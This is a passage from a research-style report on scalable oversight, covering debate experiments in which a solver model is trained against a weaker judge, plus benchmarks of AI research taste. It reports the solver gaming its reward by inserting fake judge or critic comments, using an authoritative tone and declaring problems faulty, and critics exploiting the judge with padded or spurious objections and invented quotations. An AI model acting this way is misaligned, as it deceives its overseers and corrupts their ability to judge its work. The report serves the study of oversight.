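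Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed this process from start to finish. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, here called the solver, on mathematics problems similar to those in a well-known American competition. The training relied on the verdicts of a weaker judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, instead of an answer key. The judge itself was not trained. When it attempted the problems itself, it was right 66.7% of the time. The solver began slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to monitor the training.

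In the simplest version, the judge read each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of those times the judge approved it. In the debate version, a critic first wrote a short argument against the solution, and the judge read both. The critic's reward was the share of the eight verdicts the solver did not win. The solver and critic were the same model in two roles, so training improved both together.

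Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the solutions got worse. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily. The solver had learned to insert comments that looked as if the judge or a critic had written them. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60% of the way. The solver also used an authoritative tone, took shortcuts, or declared that the problem was faulty. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

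With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver kept most of what it had learned.

| What the solver's rewards were based on | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reading the solution and a critic's objections | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge working alone and the answer key, but that is only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues give more weight to what happened after accuracy peaked. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so doesn't know when to stop training. This makes a method that stays at its peak accuracy safer to use than one that peaks and then declines.

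The decline had more to do with the training than with the solver's ability alone. Training rewarded the solver for the judge's approval, so the solver learned what the judge approved of and produced more of it. An equally able system that had never trained against this judge would have had no reason to learn the judge's weaknesses. The comparison between the two versions is also imperfect because the debate version trained more slowly. It used a learning rate four times lower, for stability, and only half of each batch of training examples improved the solver. Slower training may explain part of the slower decline, though it would not explain the higher peak.

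When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, it declined faster. Letting the solver answer the critic in a second statement made up for much of this. With that extra round, training under the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as training under the normal judge with a single round of criticism. Preliminary tests had found no benefit from the extra round under the normal judge.

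However, the critics did not become honest. In early trials without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. A penalty for exceeding 50, 100 or 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues believe that such training leads players to exploit the judge by default unless something prevents it. The drawback of the limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

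Even with the limit, the critics learned to quibble about the wording of problems, and by late in training they rarely conceded that a solution was right. One version of their instructions required them to confirm correct solutions, but this didn't change what they learned. When the judge was weak, they invented quotations from the solution and claimed the solver had misread the question.

Incentives also overrode instructions when this was desirable. Some solvers started with instructions to give wrong answers, but they learned during training to ignore those instructions and reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. This is a mild test, because bad aims might be harder to remove if a model had acquired them through training rather than from an instruction.

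Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge, in an experiment that Kenton and colleagues describe as concurrent, but with less success. Their solver became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections, and this problem worsened during training. Kenton and colleagues point to differences in the set-up, such as easier problems that the model could mostly solve before training. Two experiments with different results are too few to show how often a critic will protect a judge.

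The judge in these experiments could see the whole problem but had limited ability to reason about it. The results are therefore relevant to the later stage, which many overseers have now reached, when the system reasons better than they do. They are less relevant to an overseer who lacks facts, such as one judging claims about unfamiliar drugs.

### Where reasoning still falls short

Strong results in mathematics don't carry over to every kind of reasoning. For example, the models still make mistakes on visual tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*. The results also don't carry over to judging which research is worth doing, a question that no proof or program can settle.

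*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher had a strong and confident preference. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model in August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then among the leading models at general tasks, did about as well as guessing.

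Newer models did no better. According to Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. GPT-6.2 Astra also has the best consistency score on *Humanity's First Exam*, so a system can be highly reliable on questions with definite answers and still disagree with experts about what is promising.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best model's result could be luck. The researchers also chose pairs on which people had strong opinions, which helps to explain why people agreed. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how closely each one answered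 it. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither people nor models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed, so the scores measure only agreement with researchers.

Another test, *IdeaTaste* (2026), gave AI agents a research field's literature up to the end of 2025 and compared the research proposals they wrote with the papers the field published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short of the human researchers. They were fairly good at identifying the directions a field was pursuing but worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which texts came from AI rated the proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. The ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which counts against the possibility that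 the agents had seen opportunities people missed.

Results on ordinary office work are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. He also judges it very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, which is worrying for anyone who plans to have another model check its work.

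These weaknesses help some overseers more than others. The people who outperformed models on TASTE were experienced researchers, and a lay reader would have no such advantage when choosing between two proposals. Users do have an advantage in judging what they themselves wanted, but they would keep it even if the system reasoned perfectly, because it comes from information only they have.

### Whether AI critics can replace the overseer's advantage

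One possible conclusion is that oversight relying on the overseer to reason more reliably than the system will help only temporarily. The overseer's reasoning stays the same while the system's improves, so each new generation makes fewer errors that the overseer can catch. Recchia and colleagues make this point about the facts that people contribute, which help less as models learn more, and the worked example shows the same decline for reasoning. On this view, overseers should use step checks where they still work, but developers should not count on them for future systems.

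The other conclusion is that critics can extend the method to systems that reason better. A critic improves along with the system it criticises, so the overseer only has to recognise an error once the critic has pointed it out. Irving and colleagues designed debate with this in mind. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than other remedies to keep working as models improve, because it lets the judge use the stronger model's own ability.

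The disagreement depends largely on how hard the overseer's remaining task is. Engels and colleagues allow that further intelligence brings no advantage at some tasks, just as two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. Some checks are similar, since a person can show that 95 is not prime by dividing it by 5, and no cleverer opponent can change the result. If critics can reduce most disputes to checks of this kind, a human overseer may keep up indefinitely. But if disputes end in a judgement about which of two experts sounds more reasonable, the overseer is again in the position of a juror, and skill in persuasion will count.

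One of the experiments by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the judge can be the bottleneck even when the critic knows the answer. They used the correct answers to train a critic on two tasks. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but it improved only slowly at persuading the judge of the true verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too erratic to learn from, and a better critic would solve neither problem. This is consistent with Elasky's finding that a critic helps only judges who test its objections.

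Using a critic involves some of the same difficulties as other methods. If the critic comes from the same model as the solver, as in the training by Kenton and colleagues, it may share the solver's mistaken beliefs and fail to object to them. A second model with different training is a better choice for this reason. However, in preliminary trials, frozen critics, which did not train alongside the solver, gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. Developers who want a critic that is both independent and up to date may therefore have to train two separate models, which requires more computing power and memory.

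If the system is wrong on one answer in 100, and a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, about 86% of the critic's objections will be false alarms. An overseer who can test an objection in a minute can tolerate this, but one who needs a day in a library will have to reserve the critic for answers where a mistake would do serious harm.

Most of the evidence for critics comes from mathematics and code, where a judge can calculate or run a program. For Kenton and colleagues, the most important open question is whether the benefits extend to tasks with no definite answer, where a sound argument may be much harder to tell from a plausible one. The overseer also needs the most help with those tasks, since software can already check formal proofs and test programs.

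The judges in both *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* and the training experiments were models. A more direct test would give the same human judges answers and criticisms from successive generations of models, on questions equally hard for each generation. If the judges accepted fewer wrong answers with each generation without rejecting more right ones, the critics would be improving fast enough to make up for the judges' fixed ability. If the judges accepted more wrong answers, the critics would be falling behind.
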